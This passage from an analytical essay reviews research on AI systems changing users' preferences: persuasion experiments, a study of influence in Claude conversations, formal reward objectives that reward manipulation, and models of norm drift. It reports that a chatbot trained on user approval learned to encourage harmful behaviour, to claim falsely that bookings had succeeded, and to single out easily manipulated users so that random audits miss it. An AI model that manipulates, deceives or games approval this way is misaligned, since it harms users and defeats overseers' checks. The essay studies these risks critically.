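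Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The overall measure showed a modest shift straight after the conversations, but none two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for stricter judgements, people wanted more punishment only at the two-week follow-up. When it had argued for leniency, punishment ratings didn't change significantly at either point. This isn't very surprising, because the chatbot had been trying to change only the immorality ratings, but it suggests that a change in one moral judgement needn't carry over to a closely related one.

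For the same reason, "moral values" in the paper's title is too strong. A value such as fairness applies across many situations, while participants judged eight cases that the researchers chose because people tend to find them moderately immoral. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency by raising considerations such as the wrongdoer's motives and the pressures of the situation. Someone could accept that the manager was under pressure, and judge him less harshly, while caring about fairness as much as before.

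Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because they found the persuasive and control chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since someone may notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. But the persuasive chatbot was instructed to hide which way it was pushing them, so even people who were glad to hear its arguments might object to how it changed their minds.

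### Regret in ordinary conversations

Laboratory conversations may differ from the ones people have on their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations.

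The researchers examined whether a conversation left someone with false beliefs, led them to make value judgements that weren't authentically theirs, or led them to act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for these effects. For example, they rated a conversation as having severe potential to distort value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to the AI. They counted an effect as "actualised" only if the transcript contained evidence of it, such as the user expressing regret.

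| Possible effect | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements that aren't the person's own | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions against the person's values | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software. These figures are approximate. The classifier was within one level of human raters on a four-level scale over 95% of the time, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one, and severe cases are so rare that even a few such errors matter.

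The 0.018% comes to around 270 conversations. In many of these, users had sent a partner, an ex or a relative messages that Claude wrote or helped to write, and then regretted it. One phrase the researchers quote is "I should have listened to my own intuition". This user had acted against a preference they still had, or at least thought they'd had at the time. Such regret is evidence that AI changed what someone did, and it suggests that their underlying preferences persisted.

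A real change in values would be much harder to find this way. Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, approved of her new values, so she would have expressed no regret. Similarly, if a chatbot gradually changed what someone cared about and they were happy with the result, the classifier would find no complaint in their conversations. The lack of actualised cases is therefore weak evidence that people's value judgements remained their own.

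Single transcripts also don't show what someone valued before the conversation, or whether she followed the advice after closing the app. People who regret following it may never come back to say so. Separate transcripts can't show a change that builds up over many conversations. If the woman asked her companion every night whether a friend had treated her badly, each answer might be mild, but a year of them could turn her against the friend.

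Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those with evidence that someone had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when there was evidence that someone had acted against their values or made value judgements that weren't their own. This sample included some actualised cases of distorted value judgement, so the finding of none applies only to the 1.5 million conversations.

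This pattern makes sense if people disapprove of an influence only when they recognise it. Users have reason to complain when a message they sent has ended a relationship, but not when they have just been told that their suspicions are correct. But the ratings don't show that people prefer harmful replies, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. A person may also want to hand a decision to someone else, and may do so without giving up her own values.

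### What has moved so far

Most of the evidence concerns first-order preferences and judgements about particular cases. Moral ratings aren't strictly preferences, since someone can judge an act wrong and want to do it anyway. They still belong in the comparison because they help determine what people want on reflection.

| Layer | What the studies found | Last measurement | Strength of the evidence |
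|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary wants | Friendly chatbots increased people's intention to seek AI companionship (Kirk and colleagues) | End of four weeks' use | Good for stated intentions, weaker for behaviour |
| Attachments | Friendly chatbots made people sadder at parting (Kirk and colleagues) | End of four weeks' use | Good for the difference, weaker for growth over time |
| Policy attitudes | Biased suggestions and ordinary conversations both moved opinions (Dolan; Hewitt and colleagues) | Soon after writing or talking | Good, but only for short-term change |
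| Moral judgements | People judged particular cases more strictly or leniently (Teng and colleagues) | Two weeks | Fair straight after, poor at two weeks |
| Reflective preferences | Average opinion shifts resembled those in deliberative polls (Hewitt and colleagues) | Soon after talking | Indirect |
| Second-order preferences | No measure reported | – | None |
| Preference-change preferences | No measure reported | – | None |
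| Basic values | No direct measure reported | – | None |

None of the studies reports asking people what they wished they wanted or how they would like their preferences to form, and none tracked people's basic values over several months. Any of these layers could have changed without the researchers noticing, so the blank rows are not evidence that they resist change.

Kirk and colleagues did not measure second-order preferences, which makes their results harder to interpret. The 23% of people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less may have been unwilling, willing or indifferent, like Frankfurt's three addicts. An app that reminded them to stop would help the unwilling ones but might only annoy the rest.

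Detecting a change in basic values would require a longer study. People's answers about their values fluctuate, as they did in the Dutch survey, so researchers who measured them only once before and once after a month of chatbot use could easily mistake a fluctuation for an effect of AI, or miss a small real change. They would need several measurements over a year or more, and a randomly chosen group that used the chatbot less.

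Second-order preferences would be easier to measure in a trial like Kirk and colleagues'. Following DeMarree and colleagues, researchers could ask participants how much they want to talk to the chatbot and how much they would like to want to, before the trial, during it and some months after it ends. If participants wanted to talk to the chatbot more but didn't want that desire to grow, the chatbot would be producing wants that people would rather not have. If both ratings rose, participants would say they were content, and researchers would need the pre-trial answers to judge whether the chatbot had also changed the standard by which participants approved of it.

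## What goes wrong when a system can change the preferences it serves

An AI system that can change what users want can satisfy them either by giving them what they already want or by leading them to want something easier to supply. A developer who rewards the system for satisfied users rewards both.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow, especially if it helped to change her mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to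 eat well. Alice now eats badly, feels fine about it and approves of the result, though she would have been horrified by it when she made the first request.

### A decision process in which preferences change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action *a* in the current state *s*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*. A reward function *R* scores each step. Training is meant to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the average total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon.

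This description has only one reward function, so it assumes that the person's preferences never change. Carroll and colleagues remove that assumption in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add a preference state θ, which can change from step to step, and give each θ its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

which is the probability of each possible next situation and next set of preferences, given the present ones and the system's action. For the companion app, *s* might include the time of night and the conversation so far, *a* would be its next reply, and θ would be what the woman wants. Her preferences tomorrow can therefore depend on what the app writes tonight.

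In this framework, θ includes a person's preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else about her that affects how she would rate an outcome, because current methods for learning reward functions can't reliably separate these.

A policy is optimal for a particular θ if it gets the highest possible total when R_θ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ that the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which values of θ count before "the best policy" has a definite meaning.

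### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave them out. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving them out turns him back. These are his scores for each step:

| | Leave them out | Show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

With his original preferences, Bob would score never showing them at 30 over three steps and always showing them at −300. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score never showing them at −300 and always showing them at 300. In each case he also scores the steps when he would have the other preferences, so no policy is best under both sets.

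One apparently fair solution is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob hates it. Every later exposure scores 100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, always showing the theories scores −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing them scores 10H.

| Horizon (steps) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
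|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Always show them | −100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 800 |

If a system is rewarded at each step according to the user's preferences at that step, it can get more reward by influencing those preferences when its horizon is three steps or longer. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

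Bob's pleasure at the end is not enough to justify the result. Saying that he is better off assumes that 100 points from one Bob can cancel out 100 from the other, but the example doesn't put their scores on a common scale. Letting the original Bob object more strongly wouldn't help, because the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own scores.

A second example makes real-time reward look worse. Suppose a person scores each step like this:

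| | Do nothing | Influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Before she changes | 5 | 0 |
| After she changes | 25 | 20 |

She scores being left alone 5 points higher than being influenced, both before and after the change. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gets more reward for acting against a preference she never loses, because she scores everything higher after the change. Unlike in Bob's case, we don't have to choose between two opinions.

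### Holding people to what they used to want

A developer could instead score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. This seems to remove any reason for the system to change them, and it would protect Bob if the system learned his preferences before he saw any conspiracy theories.

If a recommender system learned a man's preferences after he had come to believe conspiracy theories, it would keep showing him those theories, and would even convert him again if he later lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in: the system holds a person to the preferences they had when it learned them. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man wants while he still endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging those ways of thinking, although he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking people about their preferences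 periodically may not help, because someone whose preferences the system has locked in will report the same ones.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, and he would then hate it. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, and he would lose 10 points a step by the preferences he would then have. With different numbers, the loss could be arbitrarily large.

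Derek said he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, so it seems reasonable for the assistant to help him start. It is much harder to defend pushing him to continue for years after he has tried it and wants to stop. The initial-reward objective treats the two alike, because nothing he learns from being a poet can change the scores.

### Approval that the system produced

The opposite approach is to score every step by the preferences the person has at the end. Hindsight can correct factual mistakes, as it did for the shopping chatbot's customers. But a system that can change what people want can also change the preferences used to score it.

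Under this objective, the system gains by influencing Bob even at a horizon of one step. Showing him a conspiracy theory yields a reward of 100, because the converted Bob scores it, while leaving it out yields only 10. The original Bob's objection, which delayed the system's reward under the real-time objective, no longer counts. Similarly, Alice sincerely approves of her new diet, and a system trained on her final approval would treat this as success, even though its own soothing produced that approval.

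Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to ordinary RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. Raters often judge conversations they took no part in, and the system then has an incentive to influence the rater rather than the user.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what the system would do under each one if Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, Derek initially wants to be a poet, and the horizon is at least three steps.

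| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Show the theories | Leave him alone | Rewards changing people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final | The person's at the end | Show the theories | Push him into poetry, until the last step | Rewards the system for producing its own approval |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave them out | Push him | Locks people in, and can make them miserable |
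| Natural-shifts | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Leave them out | Push him | Ignores improvements on that course, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter the course of their preferences | Leave them out | Leave him alone | Forbids good influence too, and may leave nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leave them out | Push him | Ignores delayed harm, and makes the system less useful |
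| Privileged | One preference state that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Requires someone to pick, and can still change the person |
| Pareto-efficient with unambiguous desirability | Every preference state the person could reach, each with a veto | Leave them out | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition under the privileged objective because it would judge everything by one idealised set of preferences. Derek's case shows why choosing the right preferences isn't enough. Even if his ambition to be a poet were the correct standard, a system that served it would turn him into someone who no longer had that ambition.

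The natural-shifts and constrained objectives both need a baseline: the course the person's preferences would have taken without the system. Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing someone if it changes how likely her preferences are to take each possible course, compared with doing nothing. This definition includes accidental side effects as well as influence that the system gains from.

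It isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues concede that their choice of default for such a feed is somewhat arbitrary. The baseline may also be bad. Without the companion, the woman might have spent the winter becoming lonelier and more wary of people. The natural-shifts objective would then evaluate the app by the preferences of that lonelier woman, and the constrained objective would prohibit the app from making her less wary.

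The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and tries to allow good influence without deciding in general what makes influence good. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every θ the person could reach,

expected total under the policy, scored by R_θ ≥ expected total from doing nothing, scored by R_θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one θ without being worse for another. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future Taylors would agree with the present one that remaining undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career, but the criterion doesn't determine which.

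Kanwal and Tran say that this criterion makes alignment trivial unless we add a way to evaluate preference change. That goes too far, since the criterion gives Taylor real help, but it is true of Bob and Derek, for whom the criterion permits only inaction. The criterion also gives a veto to every preference state that *any* policy could produce, even a manipulative policy. Suppose an honest conversation would help the woman settle on two evenings a week. If a more ruthless companion could have made her want to talk all night, the preferences she would then have had could veto the honest conversation. It seems odd to give so much power to preferences that she doesn't have and that only manipulation could give her.

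### Why a shorter horizon is no general cure

Under real-time reward, a system that plans only one or two steps ahead doesn't gain reward by influencing Bob. This suggests that developers could prevent harmful influence by keeping horizons short, but Carroll and colleagues show that the horizon matters in three ways, not all of which favour a short one.

A short planning horizon can prevent some kinds of influence, because a system that plans two steps ahead can't discover a strategy that takes ten. It can also make influence not worth the initial loss, as with Bob. But it can make a system ignore later harms. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the site less afterwards. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

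All three effects appear in one of their numerical examples. The system earns 1 point a step if it leaves the person alone. If it changes her preferences, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps. It then earns 9 points in the next step and one point less in each step after that, eventually falling below zero.

| Horizon (steps) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
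| Leave her alone | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Influence her | −10 | −20 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 19 | 15 |

Influencing people's preferences is worthwhile for the system only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer could therefore create the incentive by shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 or by lengthening it from 3 to 10. A real system can also influence people in many ways, each worthwhile over its own range of horizons, so lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might make it worthwhile to get people addicted.

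Under real-time reward, a very long horizon can itself create an incentive to change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two preference states, no chance events and no way back after the change. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, influence always yields a higher score overall once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss is spread over more steps.

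It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The length of a session depends partly on what the system recommends later, although the system looks short-sighted because it picks only one video at a time. If a company keeps retraining the predictor on data from its own recommendations, the choices tend towards those of a system that plans the whole session. The proof of this result assumes accurate predictions and users who behave the same way over time, so real feeds may only partly behave like such a system.

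### Harmful and helpful changes with the same numbers

Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, with different labels. Many people would think it acceptable to nudge Diana but wrong to convert Bob, yet any objective that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a system that might face either person at random. If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, every such objective gets one of the two cases wrong.

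One objection is that the example leaves out whatever makes the cases different, so a fuller description would solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to get people to express everything relevant as reward. That is probably true, but the layers of preference suggest where to start. Tired Diana may wish that she wanted to exercise, and may have hired the trainer to overrule her on evenings like this. Bob does not want to believe conspiracy theories and never agreed to anything that would make him believe them. If so, the important differences are in their second-order preferences and their preferences about how they change.

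The formalism records which preferences a person has at each step, but not whether she endorses them or how she came to have them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can express meta-preferences only indirectly. Bob's −100 might mean that he finds the theories unpleasant to read, or that he objects to what they would do to him. A more entertaining version would remove his objection in the first case but would be worse in the second.

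The framework handles stability better. The transition rule *T* describes how θ changes from step to step, which determines whether a preference recovers from a disturbance. In the examples, Bob stops being a conspiracy theorist and Diana loses her energy as soon as the system stops influencing them, so neither new preference is stabilised. But most of the objectives give stable preferences no extra weight. The natural-shifts objective comes closest, because it still counts preferences that would have lasted without the system, though these could include a settled prejudice as well as a vocation.

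### What language models learn from a thumbs-up

These examples show which policies would earn the most reward, but training might not find them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users who gave the ratings.

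In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, the chatbot learned to claim that failed ticket bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

Neither case requires the chatbot to change what anyone wants, because the therapy users already had the harmful desire and the travellers only had a false belief. In a third setting, which is closer to Alice and Bob, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers had arranged for users who went ahead to enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic.

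The chatbot could also single out users who were easy to manipulate. Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users easy to manipulate and had the others rate more sensibly. Even when just 2% were easy to manipulate, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. However, the chatbot's background text contained hints about which users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users may be harder to identify.

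The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another language model helped more, but sometimes left the chatbot with subtler forms of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

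This is good evidence that a model trained on users' approval can learn manipulative strategies when they earn more approval, even if it began with almost none. The study had no human users, so it gives no evidence about how often manipulation would earn more approval from real people or whether their preferences would change.

### When a whole population's norms move

More recent work considers longer periods and larger groups. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, argues that alignment can't be a target set once in training when systems interact with people repeatedly. It describes a 2024 proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge a system by how satisfied each party is over the whole course of events, not by single outputs. That would help catch delayed harms such as those from clickbait. But if a party's preferences change along the way, someone still has to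 decide which preferences to use when judging that party's satisfaction.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values from the past and pulls the user back towards them. For a single user, the equations are

rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

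rate of change of M = λ(V − M).

V is what the user values, M is the assistant's estimate of those values, and E is the values that suit current social conditions. The user learns from those conditions at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards her past values.

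If social conditions change at a steady speed, the user ends up following them at a fixed distance:

lag = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps.

With the paper's default learning rate of 0.05, this gives the following lags. The default values of α and λ are both 0.1.

| Pull towards past values (α) | Assistant updates slowly (λ = 0.1) | Assistant updates quickly (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 20 steps |
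| 0.1 | 40 steps | 24 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 40 steps |

The default assistant doubles the lag. The user may not notice, because the assistant's picture of her stays the same distance behind her however strongly the assistant pulls her back. In the model, people use an assistant less only when it seems to match them poorly, so they keep relying on one that is holding them back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and sycophancy would make it harder to escape by hiding the mismatch.

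They also prove that, for a single user under steady change, any increase in α makes the user worse off. This is to be expected, because the model assumes that the assistant only pulls people backwards and that people do better the closer they are to E. The formula for the lag is more informative, because it shows that an assistant does far less damage if it updates quickly.

The simulations also include sudden changes in norms. After a large change, a population with α at 0.5 was still far from the new norms when the simulation ended 120 steps later, while one with α at 0.1 recovered quickly. Tomašev and colleagues describe the first population as trapped, but the equations for a single user imply only a long delay. If the norms then stay fixed, the remaining gap eventually shrinks by about 0.8% a step when α is 0.5, compared with 2% when it is 0.1 and 5% when there is no pull.

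The delay may also spread to institutions if they respond to what people value. Suppose institutions move towards people's values as fast as people learn from social conditions. By the paper's formula, norms would then change at half the speed of the outside forces driving them if assistants exerted no pull, and at a third of that speed with the default assistant.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the pull whenever a user is far from current norms, while updating the assistant's model of her faster. In their simulations, this lets people adapt sooner. But a real assistant could not measure E directly and would have to rely on a substitute, such as what most people now value.

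The model also assumes that norms change for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them. The same problem arises for individuals, because the model cannot represent someone who has considered a new norm and rejected it. Suppose it became normal to talk to an AI companion every night, but the woman had thought it through and settled on two evenings a week. She would count as badly adapted under the model, and an assistant that followed the adaptive rule would weaken its support for her preference because it differed from the norm.

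## What an accurate model of preferences would have to contain

That assistant would fail the woman because its model of her has nowhere to record that she considered the new norm and rejected it. Some of the earlier failures have a similar cause. For example, Diana and Bob looked alike because the numbers didn't include how each felt about the change. One way to work out what an accurate model needs is to ask which mistakes a system would make without each part.

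### What each part is for

A model needs separate layers because a single estimate may match none of them. If the woman craves the companion seven nights a week but would choose two on reflection, a system that averages these will aim for four or five, which matches neither preference. The model also has to record the conflict, because someone content with four or five nights would produce the same average.

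Her reflective preference is also about a whole week. A reward function that scores each night separately can't express "two evenings a week" unless its description of each night includes how many evenings she has already used. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the same point about the wish to keep a promise.

The model needs to represent beliefs separately from preferences. Suppose she stays in because she thinks her friends are tired of her, when they actually assume she is busy. If the model stores only her preference for staying in, leaving her mistaken looks more respectful of her tastes than telling her the truth. As Carroll and colleagues noted, current methods can't reliably separate beliefs from preferences, so this part of the model is easier to specify than to build.

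A model of preferences must track change over time, or it will lock a user into her old preferences. It must also record the system's own actions. Suppose she began staying up past midnight in the week the system started messaging her at half past eleven. Without a record of those messages, the system would treat the late nights as new evidence of what she wants, and no one could use the model to check whether a preference came about in a way that bypassed her judgement.

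The model would also have to include a person's preferences about how she changes. Without them, it can't distinguish a trainer she hired to push her from a company that pushes her without asking.

The model must also account for how asking a question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates than death rates, though the probabilities were identical. Some researchers model such effects with the kind of mathematics used in quantum theory, where the order of two measurements can change the results. If the app asks the woman at breakfast whether she would like to cut down, and at midnight whether she would like to keep talking, she may well say yes to both. The model should store the wording and time of each question with her answer, or it will record preferences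 that the questions prompted as ones she already had.

Finally, the model has to represent several kinds of uncertainty. An estimate that she is 50% likely to prefer talking over phoning a friend could mean that the system has too little data, that she wavers, or that she has no settled preference. More data would help in the first case but not in the last, where there is no settled preference yet to discover. Such a gap may not matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who prefers A to four other objects can choose A without ranking the other four.

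A model can leave gaps by giving each option a range instead of a single number. If talking is worth 4 to 7, phoning 5 to 6 and sleeping 1 to 2, then sleeping comes last, but the model doesn't rank the other two. A system that had to use single numbers would invent a ranking for them. It might then act on that ranking until the woman came to share it.

### Kanwal and Tran's layers and equation

Kanwal and Tran include more of these parts than the other proposals considered here. They divide preferences into four layers.

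| Layer | What it contains | The woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term wants | Urges for comfort, pleasure or relief | More conversation tonight |
| Instrumental goals | Things she wants as a means to something else | Using the companion to calm down before bed, though a bath might do |
| Identity | Lasting commitments, including some about which motives to act on | Being a friend people can rely on |
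| Values | Broad, persistent aims, such as security or benevolence | Caring about other people |

The layers differ mainly in how long they last and how abstract they are, so none of them shows whether the woman has thought a preference through. In Kanwal and Tran's example, a man works to support his family, but his job starts to harm his family life. They suggest revising his goal of earning more so that it again serves his deeper commitment to his family. That is sensible in his case, but always favouring the more lasting layer would be a mistake. If the woman's family taught her to despise neediness, that attitude may be part of her identity, and her short-term wish for company tonight might still be better justified.

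Their equation for what happens next is

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

In the equation, x is her situation, θ is her layered preferences and b is her beliefs about the world. The app's action, such as its next reply, is a, and m is the interaction structure, which covers how the app presents information, frames options and asks questions. The equation gives the probability of each possible next situation, preferences and beliefs, given the present ones, the app's action and the interaction structure.

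Unlike Carroll and colleagues' version, this one separates beliefs from preferences, and the system's actions from the design around them. The second separation helps show who is responsible for a change. The system may generate each reply, but the company decides whether the app opens in the middle of last night's conversation, so the design could keep her up even if every reply is harmless.

### The five constraints

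In this framework, the system tries to improve the person's wellbeing over the whole course of events. Wellbeing here includes how well her life goes and how far it satisfies her preferences. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so the system has to estimate it from what she does and says. Because the system can also change what she does and says, Kanwal and Tran limit how it may pursue the estimate.

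| Constraint | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her layers must not conflict too much over time | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she must not wish too strongly that things had gone differently | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences must stay close to the baseline | Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and each Δₜ ≤ δ_max |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences must not be expected to grow | E[error at t+1] ≤ error at t, for each such belief |
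| Empowerment | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her future | None given |

In the table, s combines her situation and beliefs, τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is her final preference state, and γ can give distant conflicts less weight. ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max are limits that somebody has to choose. Δₜ is the distance between her expected preferences with the system and those under the baseline.

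To see how a coherence score works, suppose her short-term wants favour talking over sleeping by 0.8 to 0.2, while her values favour sleeping by 0.7 to 0.3. One measure that Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each layer with the average of the two. The average here is 0.55 for talking and 0.45 for sleeping, so

D = ½[0.8 ln(0.8/0.55) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45)] + ½[0.3 ln(0.3/0.55) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.45)] ≈ 0.13.

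The score is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It ranges from 0, for complete agreement, to ln 2, or about 0.69. Her layers therefore score fairly low, even though they favour opposite actions. The scores for thirty such nights would add up to about 4.0 if later nights counted as much as earlier ones.

### Do the constraints protect her?

The app could reduce this score to zero by helping her crave the companion less, until her short-term wants also stood at 0.3 to 0.7. It could get the same result by persuading her to care less about her sleep and her friends, until her values stood at 0.8 to 0.2. The coherence constraint doesn't distinguish between these two methods.

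It could even count against honest help. Suppose another user's wants and values both favour talking by 0.8 to 0.2, so her score is 0. A good question about her friends leads her to reconsider, and her values shift to 0.3 against 0.7, which raises her score to 0.13. Someone who begins to doubt a prejudice would also become less coherent for a while. As Feldman and Hazlett argued, being torn can sometimes be good for a person.

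Kanwal and Tran describe ε_coh as the amount of conflict the system may induce, but the formula adds up all the user's conflict, including any she had before installing the app. Subtracting the conflict she would have had without the app would solve that problem but not the others.

Reflective endorsement doesn't solve them either, because it relies on her final preferences, which the system may have shaped. Carroll and colleagues' "final" objective has this weakness. Kanwal and Tran mention judging endorsement over a longer period, which would help if her final mood was unusual. But if the app changed her in the first month, her judgements in every later month would reflect the change.

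So most of the protection has to come from the limit on influence. That limit applies equally to good and bad changes. Moving her wants from 0.8 to 0.3 is as large a change as moving her values from 0.3 to 0.8, so if the two layers count equally, a limit loose enough to allow the first also allows the second.

Another problem is that the formula compares expected preferences, which are averages over possible outcomes. Suppose the app is equally likely to make her want the companion every night or never want it again, and under the baseline she would end up halfway between. The averages are the same, so the measured influence is zero, even though the app would change her a great deal either way. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this.

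Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit how fast a person's preferences change, but Δₜ measures how far those preferences are from the baseline, not how far they have moved since the previous day. The total also counts a lasting change again every day, so a helpful shift of 0.1 that lasts a year uses 36.5 of the budget, while a disturbance of 1 that lasts a week uses only 7.

The hardest problem is choosing the baseline. Suppose that after three months with a new version of the app, her preference for talking every night has a strength of 0.6, and the limit on each Δₜ is 0.25. If we invent figures for how strong the preference would have been otherwise, whether Δₜ stays within the limit depends on which figure we compare with 0.6.

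| Baseline | Strength under the baseline | Distance from 0.6 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companion | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Regular talks with a counsellor | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| The previous version of the app | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |

A company would have an obvious reason to choose the previous version as the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on context, and suggest comparing educational software with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction or discrimination. Someone therefore has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable before measuring whether there has been too much.

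The constraint on factual errors is useful, and Kanwal and Tran report earlier research in which correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed their preferences. But the constraint wouldn't exclude Carlsmith's imaginary novel, which turns readers into egoists without telling them anything false. It might also exclude ordinary teaching, because it doesn't let any relevant belief become less accurate, even temporarily, as can happen when a teacher starts with a simplified account.

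Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints meta-preferences, but they chose them without asking users. They say that other choices are possible. The woman may want far more influence than B allows if she has asked for help with a habit she hates. On certain subjects, she may want none. A model that respected her preferences about change would have to learn those limits from her.

### When fewer options are better

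Empowering someone is usually a reasonable aim when a system is unsure what they want. But the woman may want fewer options, which is why she might lock the app at six in the evening. Economists have studied this kind of choice in detail.

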